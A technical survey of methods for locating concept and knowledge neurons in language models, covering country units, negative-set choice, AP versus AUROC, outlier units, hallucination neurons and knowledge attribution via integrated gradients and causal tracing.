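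The entities came from 246 countries, but about 11.5% were from the United States. An even spread over the 67 prompted countries would have given each 1.5%. GPT-2's ten most frequent countries also included Britain, China, India and France, and BLOOM's list was much the same. All of them rank in the top 16 of an online list of the world's most powerful countries. In every language tested, the ten most frequent countries accounted for a larger share of the generated text than of the news sentences.

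That comparison is fairer than it looks, because the news datasets have 100 sentences for every country and the experiment used the same number of prompts for each, so neither collection is weighted towards the United States by design. Keeping only the sentences with the lowest perplexity, meaning those the model found least surprising, probably does exaggerate the effect, since stock phrases about famous countries are likely to score well. Some of the difference from the news may also come from the age of the models' training data. Ukraine ranked fifth in the news sentences but is in neither model's top ten. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so outdated training data is at least as good an explanation for that absence as bias.

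To find out what drove the output, Faisal and Anastasopoulos took the three most frequent countries for each combination of clamped and prompted country, and counted how often those three included the clamped country, the prompted country, or one of the ten countries that dominated the output overall. The dominant ten appeared most often, but this means little because ten countries have far more chances to appear in a top three than one does. The prompted country usually came second, though this varied by language, and the clamped country had a weaker influence except in Hindi. It is more informative that clamping was generally weaker than a single word in the prompt. But the study reports no run without clamping, so we cannot tell how much the units contributed.

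The country cues sometimes made BLOOM switch languages. It wrote 5.85% of its sentences, about 52,000 of 898,000, in a language other than the prompt's, and for some combinations the share was above half. Of the 20 printed examples that begin "In Colombia," with Argentina's units clamped, 15 continue in Spanish. A French prompt about Vietnam could produce Vietnamese, and one about Cuba, with Chile's units clamped, could produce Spanish. The researchers suggest that the model ties places to languages in its shared representations.

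That fits the Spanish cases well, although "Colombia" is spelled the same way in both languages, and the word alone might make a small model switch to Spanish. Other combinations fit less well. A Chinese prompt about New Zealand, with Uganda's units clamped, produced mostly Korean. The switch from Russian to Bulgarian is also doubtful evidence, since Yong and colleagues list both as languages that BLOOM was not trained on. The language identification software may have misclassified poor Russian as Bulgarian.

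### Changing the sentences

Since the units depend on the sentences, Faisal and Anastasopoulos varied the sentences in several ways.

English-language datasets from outlets in Britain, Australia, Ethiopia and Tanzania all scored much lower than the one from the United States. Spanish datasets from Cuba, Mexico and Peru scored about the same. News originally written in Chinese scored well below US news translated into Chinese. One reason could be that American outlets write about many countries, while outlets in Bangladesh write mostly about a few neighbours and powers such as India and China. Narrower coverage also means more repeated sentences.

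Faisal and Anastasopoulos put more weight on the negative sentences, and there is a good argument for that. Suppose a unit responds to South America in general. When the negative sentences are about cars, the unit separates news about Peru from them very well, so it enters Peru's set, and it enters Chile's set for the same reason. When the negative sentences are news about other countries, some of those for Peru will be about Chile or Brazil. The unit responds to those as well, so its AP falls and it may drop out of both sets. Using news about other countries therefore specifically lowers the AP of units that neighbours share. But coverage, repetition and negatives all changed together between these datasets, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

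If the sentences about France keep mentioning Germany, units for Germany will look like units for France, and the resulting link would reflect one week's news. The masked dataset tests for this. The main text describes it as the US dataset with the names of countries, people and organisations hidden, which could mean that even "France" was hidden in the sentences about France. The appendix specifies that the researchers masked "all additional entities in positive examples", which most naturally means that they kept each country's own name and hid the others.

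The masked dataset gave the highest neighbourhood score, and for mGPT it beat the original. So the links do not depend on neighbours appearing together in the sentences used to select the units. However, the researchers masked only the positive sentences, so whatever replaced the names appears in the positives of every country and never in the negatives. Units that respond to the replacement would enter every country's set. That would raise all the similarities, which should not create a geographic pattern, but it would leave fewer places for units that could distinguish one country from another.

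In another dataset, the researchers replaced the news with nonsensical random text but kept the difference between positive and negative sentences, which was presumably the country's name. BLOOM's score was almost as good as before, but mGPT's fell sharply. BLOOM therefore seems to rely mostly on the name, and the links come from what the model already associates with it. mGPT apparently needs a plausible sentence around the name. No one has explained why the two models differ.

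While investigating the low score for Chinese news, the researchers found that their software had been dropping positive examples longer than a fixed number of tokens, for both BLOOM and mGPT. They fixed this by substituting shorter examples. This mistake is easy to miss, and it can bias a comparison of languages because some scripts need many more tokens for the same sentence. If 60 of the 100 positive sentences are dropped, a useless unit's AP falls from 0.25 to about 0.12, and the ranking of good units is based on only 40 positive sentences.

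### Is it geography?

A tree links every country to something, so some links will be correct by chance. Faisal and Anastasopoulos don't report a chance baseline. The usual way to get one is to shuffle the country names on the tree a thousand times and compute the score each time.

By a rough estimate, a random tree linking the 69 countries would get about two of its 68 links right, since about 77 of the 2,346 possible pairs share a land border. The test is easier if a real neighbour can be up to two steps away. A typical country in a random tree has about five others within that distance, and between 10% and 25% of countries would have a real neighbour among them, depending on how many sea borders count. If the published percentages measure something like this, the English result of about 50% is well above chance, but the Russian, Greek and Korean results, which are less than half that, might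 not be.

The overlap between the sets themselves is also too large to be due to chance. Each layer of mGPT has 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 units by the counting method of Suau and colleagues, so two random sets of 50 units per layer would share only about three of their 1,200 units.

A model could do better than random with very coarse geographic information, though. Six of the listed countries are in South America, and eight of the 15 pairs they form share a border. A model whose units encoded only "South America" would get more than half of its links within the continent right without encoding where on the continent any country is.

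Word associations could account for that much. News and encyclopedias use similar vocabulary for neighbouring countries. The masking experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because it changed only the sentences used to find the units, after the model had already learned from text that often mentions neighbours together.

Even removing such sentences from the training text might not change much. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on how often it appears near each other word. Suppose P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which i and j appear near each other. They assumed that for words on a map or a calendar,

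P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here C is a function of distance, typically higher for close pairs. They proved that embeddings trained on such statistics have a regular geometry, in which the months form a circle and a linear formula can recover a place's coordinates. They then removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words also follow the seasons. By the same logic, a model could connect Chile with Argentina through "Andes", "Patagonia" and "peso" even if no sentence named both countries.

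In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well fixed word associations predict location. Averaging the static vectors of the words in a place's name explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of thousands of places. The language model Llama-2-7B reached about 87%. Most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country, and a predictor given only the country would have reached 96%. Barenholtz also looked for words that track location, and found that place names in the east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which don't describe location. These results concern whole vectors and the linear world map that researchers read from them, not sets of units, but they suggest a control: building the same tree from static vectors for the 69 country names and computing its neighbourhood score. If that score were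 also about 50%, the expert units would be no evidence of anything beyond word association.

Associations and geography are not exclusive, because a model that learns only from text has to learn geography from patterns in words. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack models of the world. But a model with only associations would behave differently from one that also knows geography, because it would confuse nearness with similarity, as the link between Canada and Australia suggests. Faisal and Anastasopoulos did not ask their models which countries border Peru, or remove the units that Peru and Chile share to see whether such answers got worse, so their overlap results are evidence only of detection.

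The tree also discards most of the evidence, because it keeps only 68 of 2,346 similarities and treats strong and weak links the same. Correlating all the similarities with the real distances between countries would use the full data, and would score a model higher for placing Peru near Ecuador's other neighbours than for placing it near Latvia. Keeping a fixed number of units per layer similarly loses information, because a layer where no unit detects Peru well still contributes its 50 best units.

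### Later work

All three models were small even by 2023 standards, and none was trained to follow instructions. No one appears to have repeated the neighbourhood measurement on a newer model, so it is unclear whether the gap between English and Korean would remain in a model trained extensively in both languages.

The closest successor is *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. It measures spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, and finds features whose activations on place names follow geographic patterns. This test is better in one respect, because it uses location directly, without a tree. Other researchers have looked for neurons tied to cultures, as in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025).

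Yona and colleagues assigned one neuron to each country, whereas Faisal and Anastasopoulos assigned up to 1,200 units. Nearly all the neurons that Yona and colleagues list for places are in the first five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Brazil, India and Canada each have their own neuron, while Japan and the Empire of Japan share one. Both results could hold if one early neuron responds to the country's name and hundreds of later units respond to what the model associates with it. Much of the overlap between Peru and Chile would then be in the later units, but the published maps pool all the layers, so they cannot show whether it is.

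The finding about over-represented countries has more support from later work. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024) tested ten widely used models with four indicators, including basic geographic knowledge, and found that the models systematically over-represent Western countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues wrote 2,156 questions in 12 languages whose answers depend on the country, such as questions about laws or measurements, without naming the country. A model has to answer for some country, so its answers reveal its default country. These tests measure bias in what a model writes and need no access to its units.

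## How does the choice of positive and negative examples change the units found?

AP and the t-statistic both give high scores to units that behave differently on the positive and negative sentences, whatever distinguishes those sentences. If a researcher looking for units that encode Peru takes the positive sentences from newspapers and the negative ones from novels, units that respond to journalism will score well too. So will units that respond to long sentences, if the newspaper sentences are longer. If only the positive sentences are in Spanish, many of the highest-scoring units will respond to Spanish rather than to Peru.

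### Three negative sets for Peru

Take a positive set of news sentences such as "Peru's central bank in Lima cut interest rates on Thursday". The negative set could be random text, news about other countries, or the same sentences with another country's name in place of "Peru". Each choice favours different units:

| What the unit responds to | AP against random text | AP against news about other countries | AP against the same sentences with the name swapped |
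|---|---|---|---|
| News style | High | Chance | Chance |
| Any country's name | High | Chance | Chance |
| South America | High | Lower if the set includes Peru's neighbours | Depends on the new name |
| "Lima", "Andes" and similar words | Depends on how often they appear | Depends on how often they appear | Chance |
| The name "Peru" | High | High | High |

If the negative examples are random text, a high score is weak evidence that a unit is specific to Peru, since a unit for politics or for place names could also score high. If they are news about other countries, a high score means that the unit responds to something more common in news about Peru, which could be the country itself or an earthquake that was in the Peruvian news that week. If they are swapped sentences, a high-scoring unit must respond to the name itself or to something the model works out from it.

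The strictest negative set, made by replacing "Peru" with "Latvia" in the positive sentences, isn't always the best one. It rules out a neuron that responds to "Lima" and "Machu Picchu", because those words appear in both sets, yet such a neuron arguably holds knowledge about Peru. Swapping also produces odd phrases such as "Latvia's central bank in Lima", so a unit that is more active on sensible text would respond more to the positive sentences. One remedy is to add sentences about Latvia to the negative set and copies of them that say "Peru" instead to the positive set, so that both sets contain equally many odd sentences.

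None of these sets separates the country from its name. Doing so requires sentences in which "Peru" means something else, such as the city of Peru in Indiana. Suau and colleagues made a similar comparison between different senses of one word. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses this kind of comparison to study how the model OpenCoder-1.5B represents Python. To find neurons for the "for" loop, Wilam generated 1,440 prompts that contain a loop and 1,440 in which "for" appears in another role, such as inside a comment. The surrounding code uses names, nesting and lengths at the rates found in about 250,000 real Python files. A neuron's score is its average response to the loops minus its average response to the other uses of "for".

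The results suggest that the model's neurons respond to more than the word "for" itself, which can appear in a loop or in a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. The top neurons for the loop and the comprehension overlapped by about a quarter, compared with 5% for two random sets and 87% for two independent draws of loop prompts.

Many studies use a more convenient negative set, the sentences already collected for their other concepts. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does this when it ranks units by AP. The meaning of a unit's score then depends on which other concepts the study includes.

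### Do different samples give the same units?

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if a new sample of sentences gives different units. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested most directly whether this happens with expert units. They had three language models write thousands of sentences about each word in 50 pairs of everyday words, half of them short stories and half statements of fact. From these they drew positive sets of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 sentences, and negative sets of 1,000 and 2,000 sentences about the other words. They drew each combination eight times, ranked the units of GPT-2 by AP each time, and compared the sets of units that passed a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

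The sets of units found from different draws of sentences had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, which means that two sets of equal size share about 89% of their units. Larger positive sets gave more overlap, but the gains were small beyond 300 sentences, and 400 did about as well as 500. The choice of language model used to write the sentences also made little difference, although GPT-4's sentences were the most varied. The researchers chose 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, written by the smallest of the three models.

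Using 2,000 negative sentences instead of 1,000 made the results less stable. Overlap fell at the strict thresholds and varied more between draws. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger negative set is more likely to include sentences related to the target, since a sentence about cats may also mention dogs, and that it may activate more polysemous neurons. Neither explanation is complete, because doubling a random sample doubles the number of sentences that mention dogs but leaves their share unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the balance between positives and negatives changed.

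An overlap of 0.8 is good evidence that the units don't depend on a few unusual sentences. But every draw shares the same style, instructions to the writer and pool of negatives, so any unintended difference between the positive and negative sets is as stable as the intended one. Because the instructions told the writer to refer to the concept only by its name, a unit that responds to the string "poppy" would turn up in every draw, whether or not it responds to anything else about poppies.

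Wilam compared the effect of changing the prompts' design with the effect of redrawing the prompts. Redrawing hardly changed the scores, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 between draws. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the scores a median of 2.34 times as far as redrawing did. For Python's "with" statement, the two sets of prompts accidentally differed in the other statements nearby, and correcting for this moved the scores 5.5 times as far.

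Different draws of examples pick out some of the same neurons even in an untrained model. When Wilam gave the same prompts to a copy of the network with random weights, the top 5% of neurons from two draws overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% by chance and 84% at the first trained checkpoint. Different inputs produce different activations in any network, so an untrained copy is a more demanding baseline than a random choice of units.

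A comparison with human similarity ratings gives better evidence that the expert units reflect meaning. Fedzechkina and colleagues computed the overlap between the two words' expert units for 1,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, using three Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the overlaps and the human ratings was 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest, while agreement between people was 0.84. Units that only detect the string "cat" would not be shared with "dog", so the expert sets must include units that respond to something the two have in common.

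That result also depends on the negatives. Most of the negative sentences for "dog" were about unrelated things, so a unit that responds to animals in general could count as an expert for both "dog" and "cat". Of the units that "cat", "dog", "cheetah" and "horse" shared in the largest model, 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with under 10% for random pairings of categories and words. Negative sentences about other animals would have excluded many of these units and could have made the same model look less organised.

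The researchers also report that expert units match human ratings far better than word embeddings, which reached a correlation of only 0.25. This comparison favours the units because each embedding was the model's final hidden vector for a single word, while the expert sets drew on hundreds of sentences about it. Averaging the hidden vectors over the same sentences would be a fairer test.

### How the share of positives changes AP

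AP depends on how many of the sentences are positive, even if the unit's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that a unit fires, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold, on a share t of the positive sentences and a share f of the negative ones. If a share p of all the sentences are positive, then

precision = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a unit fires on 80% of positives and 10% of negatives. In 1,000 sentences with 500 positives, it fires on 400 positives and 50 negatives, so its precision is 400/450, or 0.89. If only 50 of the 1,000 sentences are positives, it fires on 40 positives and 95 negatives, so its precision is 40/135, or 0.30. Its recall is 0.8 in both cases.

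The balance can also change which unit ranks first. Compare this broad unit with a narrow one that fires on only 40% of positives but on just 1% of negatives. If each unit is simply on or off, with ties in random order, their scores are as follows:

| Share of positives | Precision of the broad unit | AP of the broad unit | AP of the narrow unit | AP of a useless unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
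| 25% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The broad unit scores higher than the narrow one when positive examples are common. It scores lower when they are rare, because its false positives on a large negative set lower its score more than its better recall raises it. Two researchers with the same model and equally good sentences could therefore identify different units for Peru if they used different proportions of positive examples.

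The same arithmetic can explain why a larger negative set made the results of Fedzechkina and colleagues less stable. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, the broad unit has an AP of about 0.70. With 2,000 negatives, its AP is about 0.55, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.6. Fewer units then pass a strict threshold, and if many of those that do are close to it, small differences between samples will move them in and out of the set. The same effect may explain part of the benefit of more positive sentences, because going from 100 to 500 positives, with 1,000 negatives, raises the AP of a useless unit from 0.09 to 0.33.

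The ratio of positive to negative examples also affects how to read an AP threshold of 0.5. The researchers describe 0.5 as the line between a positive and a negative association with the concept, but with 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, a unit unrelated to the concept scores about 0.29. A unit with an AP of 0.4 is therefore positively associated with the concept but still falls below the threshold. This makes 0.5 a moderately strict cut-off rather than the point where the association changes sign. The match with human ratings still holds, because the researchers measured it at that threshold.

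The problem is worse when a study uses all its other concepts as negatives. A useless unit has an AP of 0.2 with five concepts of equal size, and 0.02 with fifty. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the same share of positives for every concept and reporting the AP of a useless unit alongside the results.

Another option is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the share of positives. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A useless unit scores 0.5, the broad unit 0.85, and the narrow one about 0.70. But AUROC can be misleadingly high if the concept is rare in ordinary text. Peru appears in far fewer than 5% of sentences, so most of the broad unit's activations on ordinary text would be false alarms, and AUROC would not reflect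 this.

### Units with large values everywhere

Some units have huge activations on almost any text. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that comparing activations can select these outliers by mistake. They apply this criticism to the "language network" that AlKhamissi and co-authors found by comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of invented words, each 12 words long. Removing the top 1% of units left models unable to complete "The quick brown fox", while removing as many random units left the completion intact or nearly intact.

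Hanna and colleagues say outlier neurons could explain both results. These neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a search for large differences may find them first. They also matter to everything the model does. Storing their values less precisely can ruin its performance, and setting them to zero is a much bigger change. If the search did pick outliers, the damage would show only that the model needs them, not that it has units for language.

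AlKhamissi and co-authors ranked units by the t-statistic, which stays the same if all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. Large activations alone therefore don't raise a unit's rank, as they would in a ranking by raw differences. But an outlier, a unit with unusually large activations, can still get a high t if its activation is very steady. Suppose a unit averages 200 on the sentences and 199 on the invented words, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. Its t is about 5.5, although its activation differs by only half a percent. Setting the unit to zero removes the whole 200, almost all of which is unrelated to the contrast. The random units are a poor control for this because few of them are outliers. Random units with similarly large activations would be a better control.

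Matched pairs reduce the risk because their sentences have fewer accidental differences that an outlier could track. The language contrast uses as many invented words as real ones, but a tokeniser usually splits an unfamiliar string into more pieces, so the two conditions probably differ in their number of tokens. The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared are much more alike. Their check with false labels showed that the t-statistic doesn't select the same large units every time, but some of the units they found with the true labels could still be outliers.

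They repeated the ablation with each unit set to its average instead of zero, and the selected units still mattered more than random ones. An outlier that averages 200 barely changes when set to its average, so its size alone can't explain the damage. The selected units also overlapped significantly with those they found using other sets of sentences, which differ in length and construction.

Standardising activations deals with size before the ranking. Wilam subtracts a neuron's ordinary average and divides by its ordinary spread:

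z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the activation, and m and s are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code. A score of 2 means that the neuron's activation on the loop is two standard deviations above its mean for the word "for" elsewhere. Because a neuron may respond differently to keywords and names, or early and late in a prompt, Wilam measured m and s separately for 20 kinds of position. With coarser divisions, the sets of top neurons overlapped the original ones by a median of 73% to 87%, so the choice of how to standardise also affects which units a study reports.

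Held-out sentences guard against units that did well by luck. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that the best neurons separated concepts by about six standard deviations on the selection data but only about two on new data. Held-out sentences of the same kind would not expose the steady outlier, because its half-percent difference would appear there too. New kinds of text are more informative. The units that AlKhamissi and co-authors selected responded most to new sentences, less to scrambled words or sentences with invented words, and least to scrambled invented words. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code, while random units had a different pattern. This is good evidence that the units detect language, and it doesn't depend on ablation.

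Researchers can also combine several contrasts. Jamaa and colleagues, whose units for reasoning about beliefs failed their ablation tests, suggest adding a second contrast, between stories about people in pain and versions without the pain. They would keep only the units that both contrasts select. A unit that responds to an accidental feature of one contrast is unlikely to be selected by both. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied eight contrasts for social reasoning, including combined ones, to 20 models. It found that each contrast was fairly reproducible on held-out examples, but that different contrasts may select different units and the combined ones may be noisier.

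### Do hallucination neurons work in a new domain?

Units that detect a concept should still detect it in examples from a new source. Work on hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported as if it were fact, provides a test. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict when it will hallucinate, with "strong generalization across diverse scenarios". It found these neurons using general-knowledge questions, with those the model answered wrongly as the positive set and those it answered correctly as the negative set.

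Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and security flaws in code. They used 1,000 questions from each domain and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated how much each neuron adds to the residual stream by multiplying its activation by the length of its output vector. For each domain, they then trained a classifier to predict errors from a small number of neurons and tested it on all six domains.

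The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on held-out questions from the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on questions from a different domain. Guessing would give 0.5. All five models showed a clear gap. Code lowers both averages, because even a classifier trained on code reached only 0.585 on it. Without code, the gap is just as large, with averages of about 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them. A classifier trained on trivia is therefore nearly useless for legal or financial questions, at least in models of this size.

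The researchers conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons. Their test doesn't establish this, because a classifier can also fail in a new domain when the same neurons are informative there but need different weights. Some classifiers scored well below chance in a new domain. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so reversing its predictions would have given 0.790. Some samples were small, but if this result is real, the neurons from the code task carry information about moral questions, with the opposite sign.

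*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues also tested only how well their classifier transferred, without comparing the sets of neurons directly. Even when Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467. The training method keeps few neurons, so when several carry nearly the same information, it may keep a different one each time. A low overlap between the neurons found for law and finance would therefore mean little unless it were clearly below 0.467.

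Question format may explain much of the pattern. The general-knowledge questions require a free answer, while in the other five datasets the model chooses from a few options or labels. On a yes-or-no task, a model that answers "yes" too often will make most of its errors on "yes" answers, so a neuron that promotes "yes" will predict errors. On a task where the model answers "no" too often, the same neuron will predict correct answers, and the classifier will score below chance. The best transfers were between law and science, at about 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice tests with several written-out options.

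Changing only the instructions can also change which neurons are selected. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the number of neurons selected for general knowledge from 131 to 55 in one model and increased it from 71 to 171 in another. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The neurons predict errors within a dataset, but there is no sign that they cause the errors.

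Faisal and Anastasopoulos selected their country units on news, and no comparable transfer test exists for those units. A simple test would be to select the units for Peru on news sentences, then compute their AP on recipes, travel guides and football reports that mention the country, with the same share of positives in each. The units should keep most of their AP if they respond to Peru itself, and lose most of it if they respond to the subjects of Peruvian news.

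## How are the neurons behind a single fact found?

To find the neurons behind a single fact, a researcher can use attribution, which takes one prompt and works backwards from the probability of the answer, such as "Paris", to the neurons that raised it. Ranking units by their response to sentences about France can find many units connected with the country, but it does not show which of them produce a particular answer. A unit that responds to "France" might help the model name the capital, the currency or neither.

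### Scoring one neuron

Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and prompted it with cloze sentences such as "The capital of France is [blank]". The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They scored each neuron at the position of the blank.

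Let a be a neuron's activation there, and let P(w) be the probability of "Paris" when we clamp that neuron to the value w and run the rest of the model as usual. Then

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

P′ is the slope of P, meaning how fast the probability changes with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its real value. The formula adds up the slopes, or gradients, along the way, so the technique is called integrated gradients. Dai and his co-authors approximated the integral with 20 steps:

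attribution ≈ (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and we use only four steps. If the slopes at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.04, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, they sum to 0.20. Multiplying by 2/4 gives 0.10, so the neuron accounts for ten percentage points of the probability of "Paris". Using only the slope at the real activation would give 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which is too low because the effect has nearly levelled off at that activation.

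If only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability that the model loses when we ablate the neuron by setting it to zero. Gradients are still useful because they reduce computation. A separate calculation for every neuron would take 36,864 × 20, or about 737,000, runs per prompt. One backward pass gives the slopes for a whole layer, so 12 layers with 20 steps each need only 240 passes. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, or about 1.5 seconds per prompt, so they must have scaled many neurons at once.

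Scaling neurons together can find redundant neurons that single ablations miss. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6. Ablating one leaves the probability at 0.6, so each neuron scores zero when tested alone. Scaling both together splits the 0.4 increase between them, so each scores 0.2. A high score from joint scaling therefore doesn't guarantee that removing that neuron alone will lower the probability.

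The score also depends on the baseline. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), which adapts the method to several languages, argues that zero may not be the best baseline because a neuron with zero activation still carries information.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

Many neurons have some effect on the probability of "Paris", including neurons that respond to the wording of the prompt. To filter out the neurons that respond to wording, Dai and his co-authors used several paraphrases of each fact as prompts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only those that passed this threshold in a large enough share of the prompts.

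Here is how the filter might work for France, with invented scores and neuron A as the highest scorer on every prompt:

| Prompt | Threshold | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is [blank] | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| France's capital is [blank] | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| [blank] is the capital city of France | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| France has its capital in [blank] | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
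| Share of prompts passed | | 100% | 75% | 25% |

With a cut-off of 70%, A and B become the knowledge neurons for this fact. C scores well only on the first prompt, so it may respond to the phrase "The capital of".

Dai and his co-authors set the cut-off separately for each relation, such as "capital of". They started at 70% and moved it in steps of five points until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average. The result averaged 4.13 neurons per fact. That number reflects the target they set, so it isn't evidence that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact.

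Paraphrasing also leaves some of the prompt's content unchanged. Every version mentions France, asks for a capital and has the answer "Paris", so a neuron that promotes the names of all European capitals would pass the filter. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, nearly a third of the typical set, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

### The original results

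Dai and his co-authors tested the method on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with about nine prompt templates per relation. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so if "Paris" started with a probability of 0.60, setting the neurons to zero would lower it to about 0.43, which could still be the highest probability of any word.

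For comparison, they selected neurons by activation alone and passed them through the same filter. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%, which suggests that a neuron can be very active without contributing much to the answer.

The team also tested how the knowledge neurons respond to new text. They collected web passages that mention both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on these passages, 0.019 on passages chosen only for mentioning the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one calling Dublin an iconic destination. These two neurons seem to respond to something about the relation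 as well as the two names.

The researchers then edited the output vectors of about four neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. These were early results on a small model, and the researchers presented the edits as a proof of concept. Together with the ablations, the edits show that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but not that the fact was in those neurons beforehand.

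### Causal tracing

Dai and his co-authors found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues got a different result in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using causal tracing. They examined every token in the prompt, whereas Dai and his co-authors examined only the blank.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. The clean run records every internal state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the right answer. The restored run uses the same noise but puts one clean state back, for instance the residual stream at "France" in layer 15. Two differences summarise the result:

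total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the restored run, the total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.25. Restoring that one state therefore recovers a little under half of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also worked well, which is unsurprising because those states already contain most of the answer.

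They also restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Each layer's contribution is small, so they restored several neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. In another test, they restored a state at that token but kept the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. This suggests that the feed-forward layers in between play an essential role in processing the subject's name.

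Meng and his co-authors concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. This need not contradict the finding that knowledge neurons are in layers near the top, because the two studies searched at different tokens and used different kinds of model.

Tracing cannot identify which neurons matter or whether they serve this fact in particular, because a restored stream in GPT-2 XL is a vector of 1,600 numbers that may carry everything the model has computed about France. It also tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, not whether the model needs that state when the prompt is uncorrupted. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing doesn't predict where edits will work.

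Noise can also put a model into states that never occur with ordinary text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by swapping the subject for another. If we replaced "France" with "Latvia", the restored state would have to change the model's answer from "Riga" back to "Paris". Mamba is not a transformer, but one of its components affects the answer mainly at the end of the prompt, much as attention does in GPT models.

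*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It found the same two sites on average: early to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and upper-layer attention at the answer's position.

### Scoring neurons in larger models

Integrated gradients needs many passes through the model, which becomes expensive as models grow. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score that needs only one forward pass. Let x be the residual stream at the last token just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, and let a and v be a neuron's activation and output vector. Then

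score = log p(Paris | x + av) − log p(Paris | x)

To get each probability, we treat the vector as the model's final state and convert it directly into scores for the vocabulary. The difference between the probabilities is the neuron's direct contribution to the answer.

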